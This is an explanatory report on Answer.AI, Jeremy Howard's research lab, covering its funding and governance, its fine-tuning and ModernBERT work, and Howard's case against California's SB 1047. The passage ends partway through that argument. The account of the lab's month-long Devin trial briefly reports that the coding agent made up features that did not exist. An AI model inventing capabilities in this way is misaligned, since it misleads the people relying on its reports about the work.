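# Answer.AI and Jeremy Howard's case against California's SB 1047

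## What is Answer.AI, and who founded and funded it?

Answer.AI is a small research and development company that builds practical tools on top of existing AI models and releases many of them as open-source software. Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher and teacher, founded it in December 2023 with Eric Ries, who wrote the business book *The Lean Startup*.

Howard reached a wider public in 2024 as a critic of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. He argued that it would stifle open-source AI and make AI less safe, and the governor vetoed it that September. Howard wrote his April 2024 submission on the bill in his own name, not on behalf of Answer.AI. His work still gave people a reason to listen, because he had taught AI to many practitioners and his company depends on altering models that other organizations have trained and released, though that dependence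 also gave him a stake in the outcome.

A modern AI model consists of a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first and usually most expensive stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a passage but is not yet adapted to a task such as answering questions. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model to change what it does, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter; Howard and others in the SB 1047 debate often say "open source" instead. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and total FLOP measures how much computing a training run used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each fragment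 of text, so a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of training text needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The founders and the plan

*A new old kind of R&D lab* (Howard, 2023) announced the company on December 12, naming Howard chief executive and Ries founding director. Howard had earlier co-founded Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, and fast.ai, which taught people to train neural networks. His best-known research is ULMFiT, a fine-tuning method he published with Sebastian Ruder in 2018. It takes a language model trained on general text, trains it further on text from the field where it will be used, and then trains it for a specific task.

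Howard says ULMFiT is the basis of all today's popular language models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. This overstates its role, because the neural-network design behind those models came from researchers at Google. But the models do follow the same broad sequence of general training and then adaptation, and Howard has built a career on how much adaptation can achieve. In *AI Magic*, an August 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he said he gets "very offended at the idea of starting from random weights", meaning training a model from scratch when somebody has already trained a similar one.

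Ries, whose background was in business, wrote *The Lean Startup*, which advised founders to release a rough first product early and improve it step by step. He later created the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange that asks listed companies and their investors to work toward long-term value, and he was its chairman when Answer.AI launched.

The plan they announced is modeled on the laboratory that Thomas Edison opened in 1876, when scientists understood a fair amount about electricity but almost nobody had put it to practical use. Howard thinks AI is at a similar point. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work. Answer.AI would instead look for uses for existing models. Its research questions were more modest, such as how to make smaller models practical through fine-tuning, or how to remove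 the constraints that keep people from using AI at all. Ries objected to the usual practice of doing research first and then developing products from it. He thought product goals should also guide the research.

Howard wanted a very small remote team of generalists because he thought one capable person with AI tools could now do work that used to need several specialists. He acknowledged that this was a bet, writing, "We don't actually know what we're doing." He also briefly discussed safety in the announcement, starting from the harm that bad automated decisions have done for years and asking how to fit the *applications* of models to people's needs. His later objections to SB 1047 also emphasize how people use a model.

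Jack Clark, a co-founder of the large AI lab Anthropic, did not think the niche was minor. He wrote favorably about the launch in his newsletter, *Import AI 353*, saying that nobody had yet found the right interface to AI and that text, voice and image interfaces all left him unsatisfied.

### Gilliam's history lesson

Howard then asked Eric Gilliam, a historian of industrial research, for an honest assessment of the plan and published his response, *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, on the company's site in January 2024. Gilliam was sympathetic but named several ways labs of this kind go wrong.

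The first concerns Edison himself. His laboratory was largely a way for him to do more than he could alone. He had the ideas, and most of his staff carried out experiments he set. When he turned to a new subject, the lab's people and money followed. Gilliam thinks the lab would probably have come to a halt without him.

He therefore recommended that Answer.AI also study the General Electric Research Laboratory, which gave its scientists what he calls a "long leash within a narrow fence". Irving Langmuir, a chemist with little interest in light bulbs, could investigate anything he liked there as long as it bore on a problem the engineers already had. He spent three years studying why bulbs blackened. He found that tungsten was evaporating from the hot filament and settling on the bulb wall, whereas engineers had blamed the imperfect vacuum inside the glass. The gas-filled bulb he designed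 in response lasted three times as long as any other. The same research helped found surface chemistry and won him a Nobel Prize.

But General Electric's product line set the limits of its research, and Answer.AI, then two months old, had no product line. Gilliam suggested borrowing a role from Bell Labs, where systems engineers who knew the factories, the costs and the researchers were responsible for finding the problems most worth solving. He urged Answer.AI to give someone that job, ideally full time.

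Gilliam also warned about investors. Thinking Machines, which built pioneering parallel computers, took money from the US military's research agency and from private investors. The agency wanted the most ambitious machine possible, while pressure grew to serve duller, more profitable customers such as banks. The company also spent far beyond its means, and it went bankrupt. Gilliam thought Answer.AI was safer from investor pressure because its founders held enough voting shares that investors could not veto their decisions, and nobody was demanding software-startup revenue within a year or two.

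Seven months later, Howard's account to Latent Space suggested that the lab had dealt with part of this. He said that it had no managers or required meetings, and that he did not tell people what to work on. Benjamin Clavié, a specialist in information retrieval, had decided that the field needed a successor to BERT, Google's widely used 2018 language model. He had assembled a group of outside experts to build one before Howard heard about it. An Edison-style lab would not have produced that project. Howard described the fence as a set of shared convictions that AI is too expensive and too complicated, that people train too many large models out of vanity, and that control of the technology is becoming too centralized. Those convictions may keep twelve like-minded people working in the same direction, but they give much looser guidance than someone whose job is to compare problems.

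### The money, and who controls the company

Decibel, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, invested the first $10 million at launch. An $8 million round from individual investors followed in 2024. Capital Brief's *Google AI leads among latest investors in Australian AI pioneer's new startup* names two of them, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who were then co-leading Google's Gemini models. It identifies others by position: Meta's head of generative AI product management, and founders of Hugging Face, Cohere and Together AI. The two rounds total $18 million, all the funding on public record.

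Some of these backers had an interest in how governments treat open-weight models. Hugging Face, for example, runs the main site for downloading them. There is no evidence that this interest shaped Howard's opinion of SB 1047, and he has worried about a few companies controlling AI since 2016, well before any of the backers invested in Answer.AI.

The company began as an ordinary Delaware corporation and then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated purpose in addition to shareholder returns. Answer.AI's purpose is to maximize the benefit to society from using AI. Howard said the change took about one paragraph in the corporate documents, and he explained its value with an example from Ries. If a tobacco company offered 50 percent above the market price for a startup, intending to use its technology to sell cigarettes to children, Howard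 said an ordinary company would have to accept, while a public benefit corporation could refuse.

That overstates the law. Delaware courts have allowed ordinary boards to turn down offers above the market price, and the duty to get the best price applies mainly once a board has decided to sell control. The form does give directors a stronger legal basis for refusing, since it requires them to weigh the stated benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the protection is weak if the shareholders don't care about the benefit.

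Howard and Ries seem to have understood this. The individual investors of 2024 had to invest through a single joint vehicle and agree to vote according to long-term value principles. Howard's reason was that investors readily agree with such principles in general but change their minds when a particular decision will cost them money. He had drawn a similar lesson from OpenAI, where a nonprofit board nominally controlled a company whose employees expected to get rich from their equity. If the board tried to give up profit for safety, nearly everyone who worked there would oppose it. Two days before the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Howard said publicly that the structure could not last.

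The legal protections are in some tension with the launch announcement, where Howard wrote that profit and social benefit are "entirely aligned" over a long enough period. If so, the protections matter only in the short term, which is presumably when he expects the two to conflict.

Ries has since made the subject his main work. In his book *Incorruptible*, published in May 2026, he tries to explain why successful companies drift from their founders' intentions. In an excerpt, *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech*, Ries (2026) describes a gathering of nearly a thousand people in honor of a founder whose investors pushed him out after he made them billions. He admits there that his earlier book taught people to build something worth protecting but not how to protect it. He blames structure more than bad character. According to Thought Economics, he uses the term "financial gravity" for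 the pull toward short-term extraction that grows with a company's success.

At a Seattle conference covered by GeekWire (2026), Ries told founders that becoming a public benefit corporation is the easiest step in the book, a two-page filing, and that they should do it before lawyers and investors talk them into waiting. His stronger remedy is a "spiritual holding company", a structure that guards the company's purpose, as the foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk is supposed to do. In ImpactAlpha's *From lean startups to spiritual holding companies*, he said that companies with such structures are much more likely to reach their fiftieth year. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because owners of already durable businesses may be the most inclined to set up a foundation. Ries also said he had played a small role in designing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which serves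 a comparable purpose.

The founders have described a lighter arrangement at Answer.AI, with a public benefit charter, a voting agreement, and control by the founders. Howard wrote at the launch that Ries had helped him ensure the company would always reflect "my vision and strategy". This arrangement is a reasonable defense against impatient investors, but it makes the lab more dependent on Howard, the same weakness Gilliam saw in Edison's lab.

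### From free courses to a company with customers

Answer.AI has the same purpose as its predecessor, fast.ai, which Howard and the mathematician Rachel Thomas started in 2016 because they feared that a small elite would control a powerful technology. Everything fast.ai made was free, including its courses and a software library for training neural networks. It also preferred to work cheaply, and in 2018 it beat entries from Google and Intel in a Stanford competition to train image models quickly.

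In November 2024 fast.ai joined Answer.AI. In *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, Howard (2024) explained that making AI accessible used to mean teaching people to train their own models. He wrote that anyone can now use a chatbot, but people struggle when they have to change or fix what it has written for them. The new course therefore taught people to write code with AI in small steps on Solveit, the lab's own platform, and unlike earlier courses, it charged students.

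Thomas left AI in 2023, burnt out, to take a master's degree in microbiology and immunology. In *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup*, Thomas (2026) describes her move to Answer.AI as a return to the work she and Howard had begun together. She shares many of AI critics' objections, and she thinks the technology will be shaped partly by whether open source is protected.

Many of the lab's researchers came from Howard's circle, and they often lacked the usual credentials. Benjamin Warner, who wrote much of the code behind the BERT successor, has no degree in mathematics or computer science but stood out in the fast.ai community. Johno Whitaker, who had worked from Zimbabwe with African startups, joined Warner on the lab's first release, a system for fine-tuning large models on gaming graphics cards. Kerem Turgutlu, a former master's student of Howard's, then improved its method.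 Austin Huang, who had run AI groups at Fidelity and Pfizer, built a tool for programming graphics chips. Clavié, by contrast, was a stranger to Howard, who wanted to hire him after reading his code.

In 2024, Howard aimed for a permanent staff of about twelve who would produce thousands of commercially successful products. Answer.AI had 14 people by May 2025, according to The MAD Podcast's *Jeremy Howard on Building 5,000 AI Products with 14 People* (2025). As of late 2026, no later headcount is public, nor is any revenue figure or funding round after 2024.

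The courses are the only source of income with a public price. The sales page for *Solve It With Code* listed the first course at $200, and another version of the page listed a price of $500. *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue* (2025) puts the first intake at 1,000 people, which at $200 each would have brought in about $200,000, a little over one percent of what investors had put into the company.

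## What has the lab built, and how well does it work?

Apart from its courses, Answer.AI gives away most of what it makes. Its two most substantial research results are a way to fine-tune very large models on gaming graphics cards (March 2024) and ModernBERT, a small model for searching and classifying text (December 2024). Other developers have adopted both. The lab also has firm views about how people should work with AI, but there is much less evidence for them.

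### Fine-tuning a very large model at home

The obstacle was memory. According to the lab's announcement, *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024), gaming cards calculate nearly as fast as data-center cards that cost over ten times more. But they hold at most 24 GB, and the best data-center cards of the time held 80 GB. A model with 70 billion weights normally takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight:

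70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

*Quantization* stores each weight less precisely. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the sum becomes:

70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB

That is too much for one gaming card, but two have 48 GB between them. The remaining 13 GB has to hold everything else training needs, such as intermediate results and the corrections to be applied.

However, quantization makes ordinary training impossible. Training makes tiny adjustments to each weight, too small to move a 4-bit number from one of its 16 possible values to another. QLoRA, a method from Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington, avoids this problem by freezing the compressed weights and training small matrices added alongside them, which usually amount to less than 1 percent of the model. Dettmers's team had already fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB card, but the card was expensive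 and the model nearly filled it.

The simplest way to split a model across two cheap cards is to put the first half of its layers on one and the second half on the other, but this leaves one card idle while the other works. Meta's FSDP (fully sharded data parallel) instead gives each card a slice of every layer. To use a layer, a card copies the missing slices from the other card, does its calculation and deletes the copies. Both cards can then work at the same time on different training examples.

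Answer.AI's contribution was to make QLoRA and FSDP work together, with help from Dettmers and from engineers at Hugging Face. According to the lab's technical follow-up, *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs* (2024), the main incompatibility was that most quantization software stored weights as integers, while FSDP could only handle floating-point numbers. Benjamin Warner at Answer.AI and Titus von Koeller at Hugging Face independently thought of storing the 4-bit data in a floating-point format so that FSDP could move it around like any other weights.

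More bugs followed. FSDP did not copy the information needed to decompress the weights. Loading the model required putting all of it on one card first, which defeated the purpose. And each time a weight came back from the computer's main memory, the software compressed it again, which gradually turned a trained model into noise. The lab argued that nobody else had much reason to fix all this, since academics get little credit for combining existing tools and large companies already own the expensive cards. That seems right, and this is the kind of problem Howard and Ries founded the lab to work on.

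The team fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight model on two gaming cards. A suitable desktop cost under $10,000, compared with about $150,000 for a machine with four of Nvidia's H100 data-center cards. The memory sum above makes the result look a little better than it was, because the system also had to store unused weights in the computer's main memory. The lab described its script as an early preview and advised people uncomfortable with debugging to wait a few months.

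The word "train" in the announcement's title could also mislead, because the method fine-tunes an existing model, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in his blog entry *8th March 2024*. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training a model of this size from scratch would take hundreds of years on two gaming cards. Somebody else still has to pay for the base model and release its weights.

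The method spread to other projects. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* explains how to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on two 24 GB cards and credits Answer.AI. The fine-tuning program Axolotl supports the same combination of techniques, according to its *FSDP + QLoRA* page.

### QDoRA, a more accurate version

QLoRA saves memory but can learn less than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. In April 2024 the lab released QDoRA, which applies QLoRA's compression to a newer method, DoRA. QLoRA's matrices tend to change the magnitude and direction of a set of weights together, while DoRA trains the two separately, as full fine-tuning in effect does.

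*Efficient finetuning of Llama 3 with FSDP QDoRA* (Turgutlu, 2024) reports tests of QDoRA on grade-school math problems. Despite the title, the scored tests used the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, Meta's previous model. Llama 3 had come out only days earlier, and the lab had only early curves of training error for it. On those curves, QDoRA and full fine-tuning did much better than QLoRA. The scores below are the percentage of 500 held-out problems that Llama 2 answered exactly right.

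| Method | 10,000 training problems | 100,000 training problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| QLoRA | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, then compression to 4 bits | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| QDoRA | 17.6 | 31.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.2 | 26.0 |

With the larger training set, QDoRA solved 97 more problems than QLoRA, far too many to attribute to chance. It solved only 26 more than full fine-tuning, a lead that could easily shrink or vanish if the test were repeated. Every method also used the same learning rate (the size of each training step), and a rate that works well for one method can work badly for another. Turgutlu expected that careful tuning might put full fine-tuning ahead again. QDoRA therefore looks like a real improvement on QLoRA. But results from one kind of math problem on one small model are weak evidence for Howard's prediction, in the same post, that QDoRA with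 Llama 3 would let open-source developers build better models for their tasks than anything then available, free or paid.

The finished models were also slow. In the lab's tests, a QDoRA model answered 15 requests a minute on one card. Merging the added matrices into the main weights and compressing the result again raised the rate to 194.

### ModernBERT

Chatbots run on *decoders*, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using only the tokens that came before. An *encoder* uses the words on both sides of each token to turn a whole passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Other software uses those numbers to find similar documents, filter spam or pick out names. An encoder learns by predicting tokens that have been hidden from a text. BERT made this approach standard, and six years after its release it was still the second most downloaded model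 on Hugging Face.

People still use encoders because they are cheap to run. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024) gives the example of FineWeb-Edu, a project that had to judge the educational quality of 15 trillion tokens of web text. Its team had a large language model label a sample, fine-tuned a small encoder on those labels, and ran the encoder over all the text for about $60,000. Running one of the cheapest commercial language models over the same text would have cost over $1 million.

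Answer.AI built ModernBERT with LightOn, a French AI company that sponsored the computing, and with researchers from Johns Hopkins, Nvidia and Hugging Face. It is an odd project for a lab whose founder dislikes starting from random weights, because the smaller of its two versions started from exactly that. The team thought the existing encoders were too dated to be worth adapting. (They did start the larger version from the weights of the smaller one.)

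ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at once, up from BERT's 512. An encoder normally compares every token with every other token in each layer, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, reaching about 67 million per layer at 8,192 tokens. ModernBERT does this only in every third layer. In the others, it compares each token with a window of 128 neighbors, which takes about 1 million comparisons. This cuts the average number of comparisons per layer by about two-thirds.

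ModernBERT also wastes less computation on short texts. Older encoders pad the shorter texts in a batch with blanks until all are the same length, then process the blanks too. ModernBERT joins the texts end to end and skips the blanks. The team chose the model's layer sizes to suit common graphics chips, including gaming cards.

The technical paper, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), describes two versions, with 149 million and 395 million weights. Both were trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific writing. The first 1.7 trillion tokens came in passages of 1,024 tokens, and the rest came in passages of the model's full length.

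The table compares ModernBERT with BERT and DeBERTaV3, a Microsoft model that had long been the favorite for classification. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests and BEIR is a set of search tests, both scored out of 100. Speed is in thousands of tokens per second on one gaming graphics card, for short texts of mixed length.

| Model | Weights (millions) | GLUE | BEIR | Speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
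| BERT-base | 110 | 84.7 | 38.9 | 90 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 183 | 88.1 | 20.2 | 35 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149 | 88.4 | 41.6 | 147 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 434 | 91.4 | 25.6 | 12 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 | 90.4 | 44.0 | 53 |

ModernBERT barely beat DeBERTaV3 on GLUE at the smaller size and lost to it at the larger. It stood out for doing well across tasks while running about four times as fast. Its weakest result was on searching long documents when each document was represented by a single list of numbers. The smaller version scored 27.4 on this test, against 34.3 for a comparable encoder from Alibaba, and matched it only after further fine-tuning on long documents.

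These comparisons leave open whether ModernBERT's results come from its design or its training data, which the team did not release. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), researchers at the French institute Inria, tested this in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* by training a French ModernBERT on the same text as an existing French DeBERTaV3. The older DeBERTaV3 design scored higher on every task, for example 83.0 to 81.3 on answering questions about a passage. ModernBERT still beat a model of the original BERT type, and it needed about an eighth as much computing time per token as DeBERTaV3. But it was less stable to fine-tune, and some runs failed.

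The Inria tests did not include search, where DeBERTaV3 does very badly, so they don't refute the case for ModernBERT as a general-purpose model. They suggest that its design mainly improved speed, and part of that gain came from efficient software that nobody had yet written for DeBERTa. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) present such software, which runs DeBERTa ten times faster on texts of 4,096 tokens, so ModernBERT's lead in speed is probably smaller now.

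### The encoders that came after

Several later encoders match or beat ModernBERT, and most of them borrow from it. The first was Ettin, from a team that included two of ModernBERT's authors. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Ettin on public data with much the same recipe. Ettin scored slightly higher than ModernBERT on GLUE, 88.9 to 88.4 at the smaller size and 90.8 to 90.4 at the larger. Anyone can inspect and repeat Ettin's whole training process, which wasn't possible with ModernBERT because its data was unreleased.

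Weller and colleagues also tested whether encoders are still worth building when so many decoders already exist. They trained pairs of encoders and decoders on identical data, then converted the decoders into encoders by training them on another 50 billion tokens. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, a purpose-built encoder with 400 million weights beat a converted decoder with 1 billion. This supports the lab's decision to train a new encoder rather than adapt a chatbot model.

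The biggest improvement came in October 2026, when *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) reached 91.0 on GLUE and 47.7 on BEIR, compared with 90.4 and 44.0 for ModernBERT-large. Park and colleagues found that hiding few tokens during training makes an encoder better at classification, while hiding many makes it better at search. ModernBERT hid 30 percent, a compromise between the two. UltraBERT is trained on some texts with 5 percent of tokens hidden and others with 50 percent, using a separate output layer for each. Park and colleagues also found that encoders stop improving on practical tasks after 1 or 2 trillion tokens, so more data would probably have done little for ModernBERT. They kept ModernBERT's alternating pattern of full and local comparisons in their experiments.

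That design has lasted better than the scores. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish encoder, calls the design the de facto basis for language-specific encoders, and *mmBERT* (2025) extended it to more than 1,800 languages.

ModernBERT has not replaced BERT, though. In September 2026, Hugging Face's page for *ModernBERT base* showed about 4.7 million downloads for roughly one month. The smaller version of the original BERT had 90 million in March 2025. Many downloads are automated, but a gap this large suggests that most users see no need to change a system that works.

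### An encoder that answers questions

In February 2025 the lab taught ModernBERT to answer multiple-choice questions using the fill-in-the-blank ability that an encoder already has (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, *It's All in The [MASK]*, 2025). The researchers wrote out each question with its options, put a blank where the answer should go, and trained the larger ModernBERT on 20 million examples to fill the blank with a single token, such as "B".

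The resulting model scored 43.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25 percent. Two decoders of similar size scored 33.7 and 35.8 percent, and Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, scored 45.8. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, the new model scored 17.2 percent, second among small models to another encoder. When the team gave an older encoder the same training, it scored 33.1 percent on MMLU. The team thinks the variety of ModernBERT's original training data explains most of the difference.

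A programming mistake improved the model's results. The team meant a fifth of the training examples to be ordinary fill-in-the-blank exercises, but a bug set the correct answer for every blank in them to the blank symbol itself, so these examples taught the model almost nothing. Fixing the bug lowered the MMLU score from 43.1 to 41.8. The team kept the bug because the effect held up in repeated runs, and guessed that the useless examples stop the model from fitting the rest too closely.

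The model can give only one token as its answer, so it cannot explain that answer or work through a problem in steps. This limits its use to sorting text into categories with little compute, which it did about as well as the standard method.

### Devin and the case for small steps

Answer.AI's views on using AI got the most attention through a negative review of Devin, a product from the startup Cognition and one of the first to be sold as an autonomous software engineer. The user described a job in a chat message, and Devin worked on it on its own computer. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results across 20 tasks.

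Devin did well at first, moving data from one online service to another and building a tool for checking the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Then it spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that does not allow this, and made up features that did not exist. One team member spent hours on Devin's attempt at a feature, then gave up and wrote the feature without Devin in about 90 minutes. The reviewers were most bothered that they could not predict which tasks would work.

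The lab's staff chose the tasks and judged the results themselves, without a fixed standard. They counted one piece of research as a success even though its code was not fully correct, because they had only wanted the general idea. Some tasks used the lab's own unusual programming tools, which Devin had probably seen little of in training. The sample was also small, and 3 successes in 20 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 38 percent. Despite these limitations, Tangermann's *Blame Devin* reported that researchers had found Devin "astonishingly bad at its job".

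Still, another test had produced a similar result. A few weeks earlier, an engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, had tried Devin on ten tasks and reported one full and one partial success in *Testing Devin* (2024). By April 2025 the same engineer had a better opinion of it. In *thoughts on devin after four months* (2025), the engineer judged Devin worth $500 a month and comparable to having three to five interns, though it still failed when a task became slightly more complex.

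Coding agents are now far better. In late 2026 they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The trial tested one early product, so its results don't show how well current agents work. Husain and colleagues wrote only that they were sticking "for now" with tools that keep the developer in control.

Solveit, the platform behind the lab's paid courses, is a tool of that kind. It keeps notes, code and questions to an AI model in one document. The user writes a line or two of code, runs it and looks at the result before deciding what to do next. The method comes from *How to Solve It*, a 1945 book by the mathematician George Pólya, which tells students to understand a problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back over the result.

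The lab calls managing the AI's side of this *dialog engineering*. A language model continues from the text it is given, so a bad answer left in the conversation tends to lead to more bad answers. Solveit lets people edit or delete the bad answer, whereas in an ordinary chatbot they argue with it. After the change, the model continues as if it had been right the first time.

This is sensible advice, but no public study compares people who use Solveit with people who use other tools. The only evidence is the lab's own account and praise from customers who chose to pay for the course. In early 2025, working in small steps had an obvious practical advantage because the alternative usually failed. Agents have since improved, and small steps are now often slower, so the case for them depends on whether people learn more and can better maintain what they have built. That may well be true, but nobody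 has measured it for Solveit.

### llms.txt and the smaller software

In September 2024, Howard proposed that websites publish llms.txt, a plain text file at a standard address that helps AI models find information. The file contains a title, a short summary and links to the site's most useful pages, preferably also in plain text. Ordinary web pages are full of menus, advertising and layout code that make them harder for a model to use. Howard mainly intended the file for assistants that look up information to answer a user's question, such as a coding tool that needs a software library's instructions.

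Many companies publish the file. Taskade's page of 2023 product updates, for example, starts by pointing readers to it. But the file takes little effort to produce, so the number of companies publishing it doesn't show whether AI companies use it. In April 2025 John Mueller, who works on search at Google, wrote that no AI service he knew of had said it used the file, and that website logs showed their crawlers weren't checking for it. Developers can still give the file directly to a coding assistant, and crawler logs would not distinguish that use.

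The rest of the lab's software is mostly for programmers. The table lists the main projects from 2024.

| Project | Purpose | First release or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| RAGatouille | Makes it easier to use ColBERT, a search method that stores a list of numbers for every token in a document | January |
| rerankers | Gives programmers one way to call many different models that re-order search results | 2024 |
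| Claudette and Cosette | Shorten the code needed to use Anthropic's models (Claudette) and OpenAI's (Cosette) | June (Claudette) |
| gpu.cpp | Runs general calculations on graphics chips from different makers | July |
| cold-compress | Tests ways to reduce the memory a language model needs for long texts | August |
| FastHTML | Builds web applications entirely in the Python language | August |
| ShellSage | Puts an AI assistant in the command line, where it can use recent commands and their output | December |

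## Why did Jeremy Howard say SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI?

Howard mainly objected that SB 1047 made a model's developer responsible for what other people later did with it. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor users or cut them off, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. Howard concluded that if developers had to show that a model was safe before releasing it, nobody in California could openly release the most capable models.

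### The bill in spring 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version, describes a *covered model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest models at the time had probably used about 10²⁵. Llama 3, Meta's best open-weight model that spring, needed roughly 6 × 10²⁴, about one-sixteenth of the threshold.

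The bill also covered models trained with less computing power if they could reasonably be expected to do as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP "in 2024". Because training methods keep improving, this clause would have covered models trained with less and less computing power. Wiener had agreed to delete "in 2024", so the standard could have risen as models improved. The committee still found the clause unclear because it did not specify who would choose the benchmarks.

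Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a *hazardous capability*, or came close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause:

- an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
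- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

The developer had to account for changes other people might make to the model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it.

A developer who could not make this determination could still train the model, but it first had to secure the model against theft, follow official guidance and industry best practice, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down. The committee described the shutdown as covering all copies and derivative models on all computers, which is impossible once strangers have downloaded the weights. The developer then had to test the trained model. If it still could not make the determination,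 it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards, and not at all if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that someone would use the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a disaster.

The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could also order the developer to delete the model if harm had occurred or a threat was imminent. Developers had to certify their safety determinations under penalty of perjury, though the bill excused good-faith errors that they reported in time.

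### Howard's earlier case against concentrated power

Howard had opposed this kind of law before SB 1047 existed. In May 2023, leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Howard, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied that month with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which argued that a malicious or reckless person with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. The three writers thought the greatest danger from past technologies had come from the people who controlled them, and noted that some signatories ran companies that would gain power from the rules they were proposing.

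Six weeks later Howard wrote a longer essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), about a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licenses to develop them, and many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard argued that licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI progress stalled. He thought it would be a disaster if AI became the most powerful technology in history, because anyone with the full model would have far more power than people who could use it only through a restricted service.

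Howard expected people who wanted that power to go after the few organizations that had it, by joining them, bribing their staff or stealing the weights. Large companies and governments could also spend the $100 million or so that he thought it cost to train a model like GPT-4. The public would have only a limited "safe" version to defend itself with. He preferred to give everyone access, since most people are not malicious and could use the same models for protection.

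This is a serious objection to any rule that leaves a few companies with powerful models and little supervision. But it assumes that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. That is plausible for software, where one person's fix can protect everybody, but less so for engineered pathogens, where one attacker might do more damage than thousands of defenders could prevent. Howard proposed securing dangerous equipment, such as DNA printers, which he thought would be a big job but much smaller than policing the world's computers. He also thought there was plenty of time, and quoted a forecast, which now looks too low, that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent.

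### The April submission

Howard sent his personal comments on SB 1047 to the bill's authors on April 29, 2024, under the title *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*.

Howard's central argument compares an AI model to a word processor or web browser. The maker of a general-purpose tool cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. If the law holds makers liable anyway, Howard wrote, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make such tools.

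Howard also thought the definition of a covered model would catch many open-source models that posed little risk. He expected fees, audits and legal advice to keep startups out of the field, and the threat of penalties to deter researchers from promising work. He based the claim about safety in his title on the need for outside scrutiny, arguing that with fewer open models, fewer experts could look for flaws, and society would depend on a handful of providers whose failures would affect everyone. He asked the state to regulate the *use* of AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, and to hire people who understood the technology.

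The submission overstates the direct burden on small developers. No open-weight model was near the bill's threshold, and a startup could hardly cross it by accident when far smaller training runs already cost around $100 million. The risk to small companies was indirect. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models because of SB 1047, firms like Answer.AI would have lost the models they build on, even though the bill placed no duties on those firms.

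The comparison with word processors is also partly circular. SB 1047 was about tools that make mass-casualty attacks significantly easier, and no word processor does that. The main disagreement was over whether future AI models would.

### The dilemma in the June essay

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published on Answer.AI's site on June 17, Howard (2024) made a more technical argument about whether the bill's text could achieve its aims, leaving aside whether those aims were right. Wiener had promised in an open letter that open-source developers would be able to comply. Howard argued that, depending on how a definition was read, the bill would either leave nearly all large models uncovered or stop anyone from releasing them openly.

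The bill defined an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard thought a base model fell outside this definition because it only predicts missing words. A fine-tuned chatbot might meet the definition, but more than 99 percent of the computing time in training goes into the base model. Fine-tuning alone would fall far short of the bill's computing threshold, so on this reading the bill covered almost nothing.

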